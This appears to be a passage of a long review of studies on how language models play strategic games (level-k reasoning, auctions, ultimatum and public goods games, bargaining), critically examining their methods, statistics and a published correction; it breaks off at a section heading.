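Newer models can work through the steps of level-k reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses unfamiliar games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. In one, players ask for 50 to 70, and the largest bonus goes to a player who asks for exactly two less than the other. In another, the actions for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't find the answer by always subtracting the same number.

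They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally responded at the right depth, even when that took ten steps. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, their accuracy fell sharply. The mistakes came from using the wrong number of steps rather than from miscalculating a best response. Xie and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5.4.

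### What a bidder should bid

Auctions avoid some of these problems because there is often a single best bid in theory. In a sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one bid in private and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

In a second-price auction, bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. Your bid decides whether you win, but someone else's bid decides what you pay. Suppose the item is worth 50 to you:

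- If you bid 60, the extra 10 matters only when the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60. If it is 55, you win and lose 5.
- If you bid 40, the reduction matters only when the highest rival bid is between 40 and 50. If it is 45, you miss a gain of 5.

In a first-price auction, bidding your full value guarantees that you gain nothing, so you should bid less. How much less depends on the competition. Suppose there are five bidders, each with a private value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and your four rivals each bid 80% of their value. A bid of *b* beats a rival whose value is below *b*/0.8, so it beats all four with probability (*b*/80)⁴. If your value is 50, your expected gain is

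(50 − b) × (b/80)⁴

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(50 − *b*) = *b*, so *b* = 40. That is 80% of your value, so nobody gains by bidding differently when everyone else follows this rule. With *n* bidders, the equilibrium bid is (*n* − 1)/*n* times your value. The rule assumes that bidders care only about average profit.

### Errors that follow the human order

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested five models in these and other auctions. Three copies of the same model bid against one another, each instructed to maximise expected profit. Every model had to write a short plan before bidding, so even the non-reasoning models used a form of chain-of-thought.

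The table shows the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In the "related values" auctions, each bidder's value combines a shared amount with a private one. In a clock auction, the price rises step by step and bidders decide at each price whether to stay. Bidders can see when others leave in the open version but not in the closed one. A dash means there were two usable bids or none.

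| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – |

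GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, bid almost exactly at equilibrium in the three sealed-bid formats. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy outright and never completed the step-by-step procedure.

The three large non-reasoning models made substantial mistakes that differed from people's. In the second-price auction with private values, among bids that differed from the bidder's value, about 92% of people's were too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude's errors were usually too high, like people's.

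These models resembled people in which formats gave them trouble. All three strayed further from theory in first-price than in second-price auctions, and stayed closer to it in clock auctions wherever there was enough data. In eight of the ten possible pairings of the five formats, GPT-4o did worse in the same format as people. Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, made huge errors, and its order of difficulty for the three sealed-bid formats was the reverse of people's.

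The human figures call for some caution. Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published summary statistics and treated human first-price bids as "essentially at value". Winners who bid that way would make almost no profit, so the figure of 24.8 seems too high. Its near match with Claude's 24.1 also means little, because the main first-price data came from auctions with five bidders, not three. The ordering is more believable than the numbers, since even a much smaller human error in first-price auctions would exceed the 5.6 for second-price auctions.

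GPT-5-mini was far less accurate when the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of its value. Its average error was 30.2% in the first-price version and 14.8% in the second-price version. The winner of such an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the item's value, so bidders who ignore this often pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. The theoretical bid that Shah and colleagues give for the second-price version appears to equal the bidder's own estimate, which ignores the curse, so part of the 14.8% error may be sensible caution.

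Profits are a better guide here because they don't depend on a theoretical bid. In the first-price version, winning GPT-4o bidders lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. Human winners in one laboratory study also lost more as bidders were added, averaging losses of 1.68 with four and 3.68 with seven.

### When better reasoning makes a worse stand-in

An auction designer who wants to know which of two private-value formats people will find harder can test them with GPT-4o, which makes mistakes in roughly the same places as people. GPT-5-mini can't be used to compare them because it makes almost no mistakes in either format. But it is the better choice for bidding on someone's behalf in a private-value auction, at least if the rivals also bid close to equilibrium.

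This contrast rests on one reasoning model, GPT-5-mini. It is also newer than the others, and Shah and colleagues did not test it with its reasoning turned off, so they can't say how much of its accuracy came from reasoning. Poor reasoning doesn't make a model human-like. Llama's bids didn't resemble people's, and neither did GPT-4's shallow choices in the 11–20 game.

Shah and colleagues propose using models to shortlist auction designs, then testing the shortlist on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this general approach "simulate-then-validate". It requires less of a model than replacing the human subjects would. In simulated eBay-style auctions, for example, the winner's final bid came in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Real bidders on eBay and the early Amazon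 auction site showed the same contrast, although the exact rates may well differ.

Other evidence also suggests that models can be useful in this way. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. But predicting what a group will do is different from playing as one of its members. A model could correctly predict that most people ask for 17 or 18 and still ask for 19 itself.

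### Describing the auction as a rising clock

Shah and colleagues also tested whether a change that helps people would help models. In earlier experiments, people bid their true value more often when a sealed-bid second-price auction was presented as a clock. In the new prompt, the researchers kept the sealed bid but called it an "automatic exit price". They explained that the price on a simulated clock would rise from zero and that the bidder would drop out when it reached their bid. Any given set of bids still produced the same winner and price.

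| Model | Average error, ordinary description | Average error, clock description | Bids within 2% of value, ordinary | Bids within 2% of value, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 22% |

Shah and colleagues count this as a success for every model except Gemini, whose error they say was already low. That could explain why Gemini didn't improve, but not why its error nearly doubled. Claude's success is also doubtful because the human finding was about truthful bidding, and Claude bid close to its true value much less often, even though its average error fell slightly. Judged by truthful bidding, only GPT-4o and Gemma responded as people did.

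Running a real clock auction helped GPT-4o much more than describing one in the prompt. In the related-values auctions, its error was 10.7% with a sealed bid and 0.8% with an open clock. Instead of deciding how much to bid, which is difficult, the bidder only has to judge at each step whether the current price is still below its value. The clock also requires a separate call to the model at each price, so it is closer to scaffolding than to a change in the prompt's wording.

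A designer who had used only Gemini would have rejected a description that helps people. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend running several models, checking each against known human results first, and trusting a ranking only when the models agree.

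## The ultimatum game under different reasoning prompts

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Theory predicts that players who care only about money will offer almost nothing as proposers and accept almost anything as responders, but people usually offer much more and often refuse low offers. Researchers have used the game to test whether theory-of-mind prompts improve bargaining more than a plain request for step-by-step reasoning.

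### One offer, then up to five

Suppose the sum is $10 and offers are in whole dollars. Backward induction starts with the responder, who gets the offered amount by accepting and nothing by refusing. A responder who cares only about money therefore accepts any offer of $1 or more. The proposer can work this out, so they offer $1 and keep $9.

An even split of $10 can also be a Nash equilibrium. If the responder plans to refuse anything below $5, the proposer's best response is to offer $5, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because refusing $4 would cost the responder $4, so the proposer has no reason to believe the threat.

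*Simulating Strategic Reasoning* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2025) summarises laboratory evidence on how people play the game. Proposers most often offer 40% to 50% of the money, which responders usually accept, but responders refuse offers of 10% about nine times out of ten. With $10 to split, a proposer who offers $1 earns 0.1 × $9 = $0.90 on average, while one who offers half earns close to $5. A proposer may therefore make a generous offer out of fairness or because they expect the responder to refuse a low one.

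In a version with up to five rounds, the proposer makes a new offer after each refusal, and the $10 stays the same. Round five is identical to the one-round game, so the responder would accept $1. In round four, the responder has no reason to hold out for more than $1, since waiting would bring only $1, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The predicted split is still $9 and $1, but theory no longer predicts when the players will agree, because the responder loses nothing by refusing an early offer of $1. Bargaining models with discounting remove this uncertainty about timing because delay shrinks the gains.

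### Greedy, fair and selfless agents

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025, revised October 2026), Yadav, Lan and colleagues gave this five-round version to six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o3-mini. Each model played against itself. The prompt made each player greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. The researchers ran ten games for each pairing under each of five conditions, for a total of 450 games per model and 2,700 overall.

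The conditions differed in what the players had to write, privately, before each move:

- nothing;
- chain-of-thought, prompted with "let's think step-by-step";
- the player's own beliefs, desires and intentions;
- the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions;
- both players' beliefs, desires and intentions.

None of the theory-of-mind prompts includes a question about what offer the other player would accept, whereas social chain-of-thought prompts the model to predict its partner's next move.

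The prompt described a selfless person as "willing to give everything to others", but it also told every proposer, including those assigned the selfless role, to maximise its own share. In one published transcript, a selfless Llama 3.1 8B settled on a $5 split as a compromise in its reasoning, then proposed to keep $8.

To score the play, Yadav and colleagues set a target for each role.

| Role | Proposer's opening offer should keep | Responder should accept |
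|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $7 or more | $6 or more |
| Fair | $5 | $5 |
| Selfless | $3 or less | $4 or less |

The deviation score is the distance in dollars from the target, or from the nearest edge of the range:

deviation = |target − actual share|

A fair proposer who keeps $9 scores 4. Lower scores are better for opening and accepted offers, but higher scores are better for refused offers, on the reasoning that a responder should refuse only offers far from its target.

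This metric mostly measures whether a model follows its role, though Yadav and colleagues call it alignment with human norms. The fair target has good support in experiments with people, but few experiments have studied selfless players, so the selfless target is just the greedy one reversed. The score for refusals is also strange, because a fair responder who refuses the whole $10 gets the same high score as one who refuses nothing.

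### What the reasoning prompts changed

The table gives each condition's estimated effect in dollars, compared with chain-of-thought, after allowing for the model and both roles.

| Condition | Opening offers (lower is better) | Accepted offers (lower is better) | Refused offers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning prompt | −0.14 | +0.26 | −0.39 |
| Own state of mind | −0.12 | −0.17 | +0.05 |
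| Other player's state of mind | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| Both | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that proposers do best when they think about the other player, and responders accept more appropriately when they think about both players. But for proposers, asking for no reasoning beat chain-of-thought by 14 cents, almost as much as the best theory-of-mind prompt did. That prompt's advantage therefore looks more like a small harm from "let's think step-by-step" than a benefit of considering the other player. On accepted offers, the prompt to consider both players clearly beat no reasoning, by about 51 cents, but it did worse than chain-of-thought on refusals.

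Eight of these twelve effects were statistically significant when the analysis treated every game as independent. They weren't independent, because ten games with the same model, roles and prompt tend to go much the same way. If the correlation within such a group were 0.5, for example, the ten games would carry only as much information about a prompt's effect as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent games. Yadav and colleagues reran the analysis with a mixed-effects model, which allows for this resemblance. Seven of the eight effects lost significance. The survivor was the 16-cent improvement in opening offers from thinking about the other player, and it passed only at the 5% level. With twelve independent comparisons and no real effects, there would be a 46% chance of at least one such result. The abstract still says that theory-of-mind reasoning "enhances behavioral alignment", which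 is more than this evidence can support.

The effects of the assigned roles mostly held up in the stricter analysis. Compared with a fair proposer, a selfless one raised the deviation of accepted offers by about $1.27, and a selfless responder raised it by $0.75. Some of this increase occurs because the targets ignore who the other player is, so a selfless responder offered $10 can meet its target only by rejecting it.

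One of the paper's checks on the proposer results also went wrong. The researchers widened the fair proposer's target from exactly $5 to any offer from $3 to $7. This can only reduce fair proposers' errors, so greedy and selfless proposers should have looked worse by comparison. Instead, their estimated effects fell from about +0.6 to −1.2. The code probably measured the distance to the edge of the range even for offers inside it, which would count an even split as a $2 error.

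Deal rates are easier to interpret. Two fair players always reached a deal, nearly always in the first round. A greedy proposer and a fair responder usually needed three to five rounds. The prompt seemed to matter most when a fair proposer met a greedy responder, who often refused an even split. A greedy responder who refused $5 until the game ended stayed in role but earned nothing. In the published results for that pairing, 60% of games ended in a deal without a reasoning prompt, about 82% with each of the theory-of-mind prompts, and over 90% with chain-of-thought. This is only one of nine pairings, but it favors chain-of-thought, which the paper ranks lower.

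Three of the paper's co-authors also checked whether 162 samples of theory-of-mind reasoning matched the player's role and decision. Reasoning about the other player alone scored lowest, even though that prompt had the best estimate for opening offers. This reasoning often described the other player at length and left out the agent's own role. The three co-authors agreed fairly well on whether reasoning matched a decision but poorly on whether it matched a role.

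### What the October 2026 correction changed

The original version reported that greedy proposers came closer to their targets when they chose out-of-character strategies. It also reported that agents failed to behave as expected when their role called for refusing a fair offer. The correction attributes both findings to faulty code.

The agents labelled each move with a strategy, such as "propose greedily" or "propose generously". No greedy agent labelled its opening offer generous, but the code still compared greedy agents' offers with this empty category. It gave the category an average deviation of zero with no uncertainty, which made the unused strategy look perfect. The code also compared "greedy" with "very greedy" as if one of them were out of character, and it penalised greedy proposers for keeping $8, which is within their target.

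The correction does not change the estimates for reasoning prompts and roles. However, the discussion section of the revised paper still repeats both withdrawn findings and suggests that training models to be cooperative makes it hard for them to act selfishly. That explanation lost much of its support when the first finding was withdrawn.

### Is it rational to accept the first offer?

Yadav and colleagues define a rational responder as one who accepts the first offer, and they find that pairs of fair players are the most rational by this standard. The definition suits a one-round game with a positive offer. But when there are five rounds and the $10 stays fixed, a responder loses nothing by refusing early and gains if the proposer raises the offer.

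Their own tests of four newer models measured how much the responder earned against a greedy proposer. The table gives the average earnings per game, with ten games per entry.

| Model | Fair responder, no reasoning prompt | Fair responder, combined prompt | Selfless responder, no reasoning prompt | Selfless responder, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5.00 | $4.90 | $1.50 | $4.50 |
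| GPT-5.2 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $2.60 | $4.40 | $3.00 | $2.20 |

Claude's selfless responders accepted the first offer every time and earned about $1, while its fair responders always held out until round five and earned $5. Under the paper's definition, the selfless responders were rational and the fair ones irrational. Yet holding out was the better response to this proposer, because it raised its offer when backward induction implies it never should have.

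The greedy proposers reached these even splits by opening with greedy offers and then conceding. Yadav and colleagues interpret the splits as a failure to make greedy offers, but their deviation score for opening offers is zero in every greedy condition for all four models, so the proposers always began by keeping at least $7. Claude's fair responders refused offers averaging $2.50, which fits a proposer who offered $1, $2, $3 and $4 before reaching $5.

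The agents may also have known which round was last. The printed prompts mention a maximum number of rounds but don't give the number. Yet in all ten games between two selfless copies of Claude without a reasoning prompt, the responder refused offers of the entire $10 four times, then accepted in round five. This pattern would be very unlikely if the responder didn't know the limit.

For Gemini and GPT-5.2, the combined prompt raised a selfless responder's earnings by $2 to $3. Since both players received the prompt, the responder may have held out for more or the proposer may have offered more. The split moved away from the theoretical benchmark and toward the equal division common among people. Claude's results hardly changed. In the main study, the combined prompt raised the responder's earnings in the same pairing by $3 per game for two of the six models but lowered them by about $1 for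 another. Ten games per entry are too few to say much about why the models differ.

### One model for both players, or one each

Sreedhar and Chilton had earlier found a much larger effect from changing the scaffolding. In one condition, GPT-4 received a single prompt to write strategies for a proposer and a responder, then play out five rounds between them. In the other, each player was a separate GPT-4 agent that wasn't told the other's personality. Both conditions required a written strategy before play, so both included some reasoning. Each condition had 40 simulations, covering every pairing of greedy and fair personalities.

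Play counted as human-like in 35 of 40 simulations with separate agents and in 20 of 40 with a single model. The gap was widest when both players were greedy, at 80% with separate agents and 10% with a single model. The single model's failures all involved a flawed strategy. For example, some proposers had no plan for what to do after an acceptance, and some greedy responders were willing to accept less than half.

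Calling these outcomes "human-like" goes beyond the evidence here too. A greedy responder failed the test by accepting an even split at the start, although most people would accept one. The result does suggest that a model plays two conflicting characters more consistently when each has its own context. But the separate agents also ran on a more elaborate architecture, so separating the characters may not account for the whole gain.

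Refusals in the two studies can't be compared directly. Sreedhar and Chilton used five separate games worth $1 each, so a responder who refused 30 cents lost it permanently, even if the refusal led to better offers later. In Yadav and colleagues' game, the full $10 remained available after each of the first four refusals, so a responder could reject a low offer without giving up any money to punish the proposer.

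## Public goods games, where more reasoning lowers cooperation

Reasoning prompts changed opening offers in the ultimatum game by a few cents, but they have reversed a model's usual decision in a public goods game, where each player can pay to benefit a group. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials without chain-of-thought prompting and in 33% when it first had to write 15 reasoning steps. The prompt moved play toward the theoretical benchmark for a single round, which is to contribute nothing, but a group whose members all do this earns half of what it could.

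### Why keeping the points pays

In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each. Each player either contributes all 100 or keeps them, without seeing what the others do. The contributions are doubled and split evenly among all four players, including those who kept their points.

| Other players who contribute | You end with, if you contribute | You end with, if you keep |
|---|---|---|
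| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Your 100 points become 200, but only a quarter of that comes back to you. Keeping them is therefore 50 points better in every row, which makes it a dominant strategy. Yet each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total. In general, a player's payoff is

(e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

where e is the starting amount, cᵢ is the player's own contribution, α is the multiplier and N is the number of players. A contributed point returns α/N to the person who gave it, so the conflict between individual and group exists whenever α is more than 1 but less than N.

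As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain by contributing if keeping the points would make the others stop cooperating in later rounds. Punishment can also make contributing worthwhile. If players can spend 6 points to remove 30 from someone else, two punishers are enough to turn the free-rider's gain of 50 into a loss of 10. But punishing uses up points too, so a selfish player in the last round would leave it to others, just as a selfish responder in the ultimatum game would never refuse a low offer.

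### Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado ran the one-round game 100 times in each condition. In the chain-of-thought condition, GPT-4o had to list a set number of reasoning steps before giving its choice. Five or six steps were enough to cut contributions by about 60%, and longer lists did not raise them again.

Another condition tested reflection by showing GPT-4o its first answer and telling it to consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut contributions by 57.7%. The figure must be a proportional drop, because a count out of 100 can only fall by a whole number. From a starting rate of 96%, it would leave about 41%.

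With a starting rate that high, almost any disturbance would lower contributions. Asking a model to answer again may also suggest to it that its first answer was wrong, and the study had no comparison in which GPT-4o began by keeping its points. But a model that chose at random would contribute about half the time, and 33% is clearly below that. The reflection result is closer to half, so it is less conclusive.

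### Reasoning models and their standard counterparts

Li and Shirado also compared four standard models with reasoning versions from the same developers. The table shows how many times out of 100 trials each model contributed in the public goods game and cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. The last column is for the dictator game, in which a player with 100 points decides how many to give to someone who has none.

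| Model | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 95 | 49.6 |
| o1 | 20 | 16 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 96 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 | 3 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 3 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 100 | 41.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93 | 96 | 32.1 |

The reasoning version was less generous in every comparison. Greater pessimism about what others will do can't explain its smaller gifts in the dictator game, because the other player makes no decision.

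In the public goods game, reasoning lowers cooperation by amounts ranging from 98 percentage points for Gemini to 6 for Claude. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses one model with thinking switched off and on, while the other pairs are separately trained models that may differ in other ways. Unlike the other standard models, DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points. *The Memory Curse* reports contribution rates of at least 99.5% for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning.

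Li and Shirado then had groups of four agents play ten rounds. Each group had from zero to four o1 agents, and the rest were GPT-4o. The agents didn't know in advance that the game would repeat. Groups of only GPT-4o kept contributing at a very high rate, and groups of only o1 contributed about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, and the group's contribution rate ended below 50%.

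The published earnings, 3,932 points for groups of GPT-4o and 740 for groups of o1, seem to leave out the points that players would have had anyway. Forty decisions that each add 100 points give a maximum gain of 4,000, and the two figures, as shares of that maximum, match the groups' contribution rates. With the omitted points included, the groups would have ended with about 7,932 and 4,740 points, so GPT-4o's groups earned about 1.7 times as much, rather than five times.

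In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. Under the rules, whoever contributes less always earns more, because all four players receive the same share of the pool. But groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

### Groups that can punish free-riders

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added rewards and punishments to the game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose between a group that allowed these sanctions and one that didn't. Agents could contribute up to 20 tokens, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided among their group. An agent could then spend one token to reward another with one token or to punish it by taking away three. Including 20 tokens set aside for sanctions, each agent would earn 52 per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

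In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
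| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four highest contributors were standard models rather than reasoning models, and none of them free-rode. Llama contributed slightly more than the average of 18.3 among people in the experiment this one was based on. Those people mostly used punishments, while all the models preferred rewards.

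The paper's subtitle describes reasoning models as free-riders, which fits o1-mini well and o1-preview about half of the time. It doesn't fit o3-mini on its medium setting, which contributed about 10 tokens round after round and wrote that it was keeping to the group's norm. With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more, from 9.3 tokens on the low setting to 12.6 on the high one. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, so this pattern is uncertain.

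Larger contributions did not always bring higher earnings. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, but each punishment destroys four tokens. Without punishments, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For o3-mini on its high setting, that comes to 47.5, but its agents earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishments also reduced the earnings of GPT-4o-mini's groups below those of three of the five reasoning entries.

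The written explanations show how o1-mini came to free-ride. In the first round, one o1-mini agent joined the group with sanctions, contributed 10 tokens, and was punished enough to end the round with a loss. It then moved to the other group and contributed nothing, reasoning that nobody there could enforce cooperation. Llama, by contrast, was contributing all 20 tokens by round 6. It wrote that this would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 0.23 to its giver, so the argument holds only if the others respond with rewards, a possibility Llama also mentioned.

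Judging by their explanations, both models were pursuing their own payoff. Among models whose cooperation grew over time, 84.5% of the explanations for contributions mentioned maximising payoffs. The models differed more clearly in how often they also gave a cooperative argument, at 91.5% for this group and 28.1% for models that increasingly defected.

Every model, including the standard ones, had to write its reasoning before its contribution. GPT-4o never free-rode under this prompt, although written reasoning had sharply reduced its contributions in the one-round game. Future rounds and possible rewards give even a selfish player some reason to contribute, so the two results don't conflict.

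### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of these measured cooperation, including three public goods games and four prisoner's dilemmas. The models played much like one another in coordination games and in games that test strategic depth, but their cooperation rates varied widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation, it is about 0.5 when calculated from the published rates.

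Reasoning made little difference in the pairs that Affonso compared. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time, slightly more than V3 at 31.0%. Most of these games lasted ten rounds, which gave players more reason to cooperate than Li and Shirado's one-round games did. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as standard models, although both reason by default. They were the two least cooperative models in the study, and reasoning may partly explain this.

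Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. Affonso attributes such differences mainly to how each developer trains its models. This is plausible, but the study only observed finished models, so it can't isolate the cause.

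Differences in opponents may also explain some of the gaps. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played both one another and fixed programs, while nine more capable models played only the programs. Most models cooperate more with a partner who cooperates, so their rates depend on whom they play. Anthropic's two Haiku settings were in the group of sixteen, and its four larger models, which cooperated about 30 points more, were in the group of nine. GPT-5 Nano's low rate is harder to explain this way, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even right after its partner had cooperated.

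The last round helps distinguish strategic cooperation from cooperation that doesn't depend on self-interest. The prompts stated the number of rounds, so a selfish player had no reason to cooperate in the final one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, while people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

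GPT-4o was originally more generous than people usually are. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people contributed 37.7% of their points on average in public goods games. By that standard, 15 steps of reasoning made GPT-4o's play more selfish and also more human-like.

### Whose payoff should the agent maximise?

The prompts in these three studies mostly left this question open. Li and Shirado described the rules and said "preferable strategies" were uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal, and Affonso planned to test different goals but did not do so at scale.

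Contributing nothing is dominant only for a player who wants to maximise their own points. For a player who wants the largest group total, contributing is dominant because it always adds 100 points to that total. GPT-4o's 96% cooperation rate is therefore a mistake only if the agent was supposed to maximise its own points. Reasoning may have lowered that rate partly by introducing self-interest as a goal. In a five-step example that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had never mentioned self-interest.

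*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did tell each agent to maximise its own points. In four one-round dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game, the recent models almost always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so even with its reasoning switched off and no chain-of-thought prompt, so a model with a selfish goal can play selfishly without written reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, free-rode in the public goods game about 80% of the time.

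Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the goal directly in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six copies of a model hold 40 units each and can pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster may destroy what they have left. When the chance of disaster is zero, paying in costs the player and benefits nobody. The table shows how much each player paid in anyway.

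| Model | Ordinary prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, with a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Removing loaded words such as "disaster" from the prompt changed little, but adding a statement that only the player's own cash mattered nearly eliminated the pointless payments for two models and greatly reduced them for a third. Nobody gained from those payments, so they can't have been generosity. Some of what looks like cooperation in public goods games may likewise be a habit of paying a fair share whenever a prompt describes a shared pool.

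Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the selfish goal and never told the agents to maximise the group's payoff, so the change could come from having any clear goal rather than a selfish one. The selfish goal also did not stop agents from cooperating when it was worthwhile. With a 90% chance of disaster, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed about 20 units each, which was what the group needed.

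### Making it pay to contribute

If an agent follows its own interest, changing the rules may raise cooperation more than asking it to reason less. Reasoning models seem to cooperate when it benefits them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three of them, including GPT-5.2, in a game where cooperating was also best for the individual, and all three cooperated every time. But agents can also misjudge the incentives when they reason in writing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some agents deliberately withheld help or tried to bargain with it, although they lost nothing by helping.

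Tewolde and colleagues tested several ways of changing the rules, including contracts. In the four-player game, suppose everyone agrees that a player who keeps their points must pay the others a total of 60. If the other three contribute, keeping now yields 190 instead of 250, while contributing still yields 200. Another option is a mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it and contributes for them only if all four have delegated. A player who refuses to delegate then gets 100 instead of 200.

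The agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, averaged over all four dilemmas.

| Rule | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no changes | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

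These agents still had instructions to maximise their own points, and most of their explanations for cooperating referred to self-interest. GPT-4o earned the least of the six models under both contracts and mediators. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

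## Procurement bargaining measured against equilibrium

In the five-round ultimatum game, players lost nothing by refusing an offer, so theory could not predict when they would agree. When delay reduces players' payoffs, theory predicts the timing as well as the split. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with such a prediction. The agents almost always reached a deal, but they took more than twice as many rounds as predicted. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to high closed only about a quarter of the gap between its number of rounds and the predicted number.

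### How the cost of waiting fixes the split

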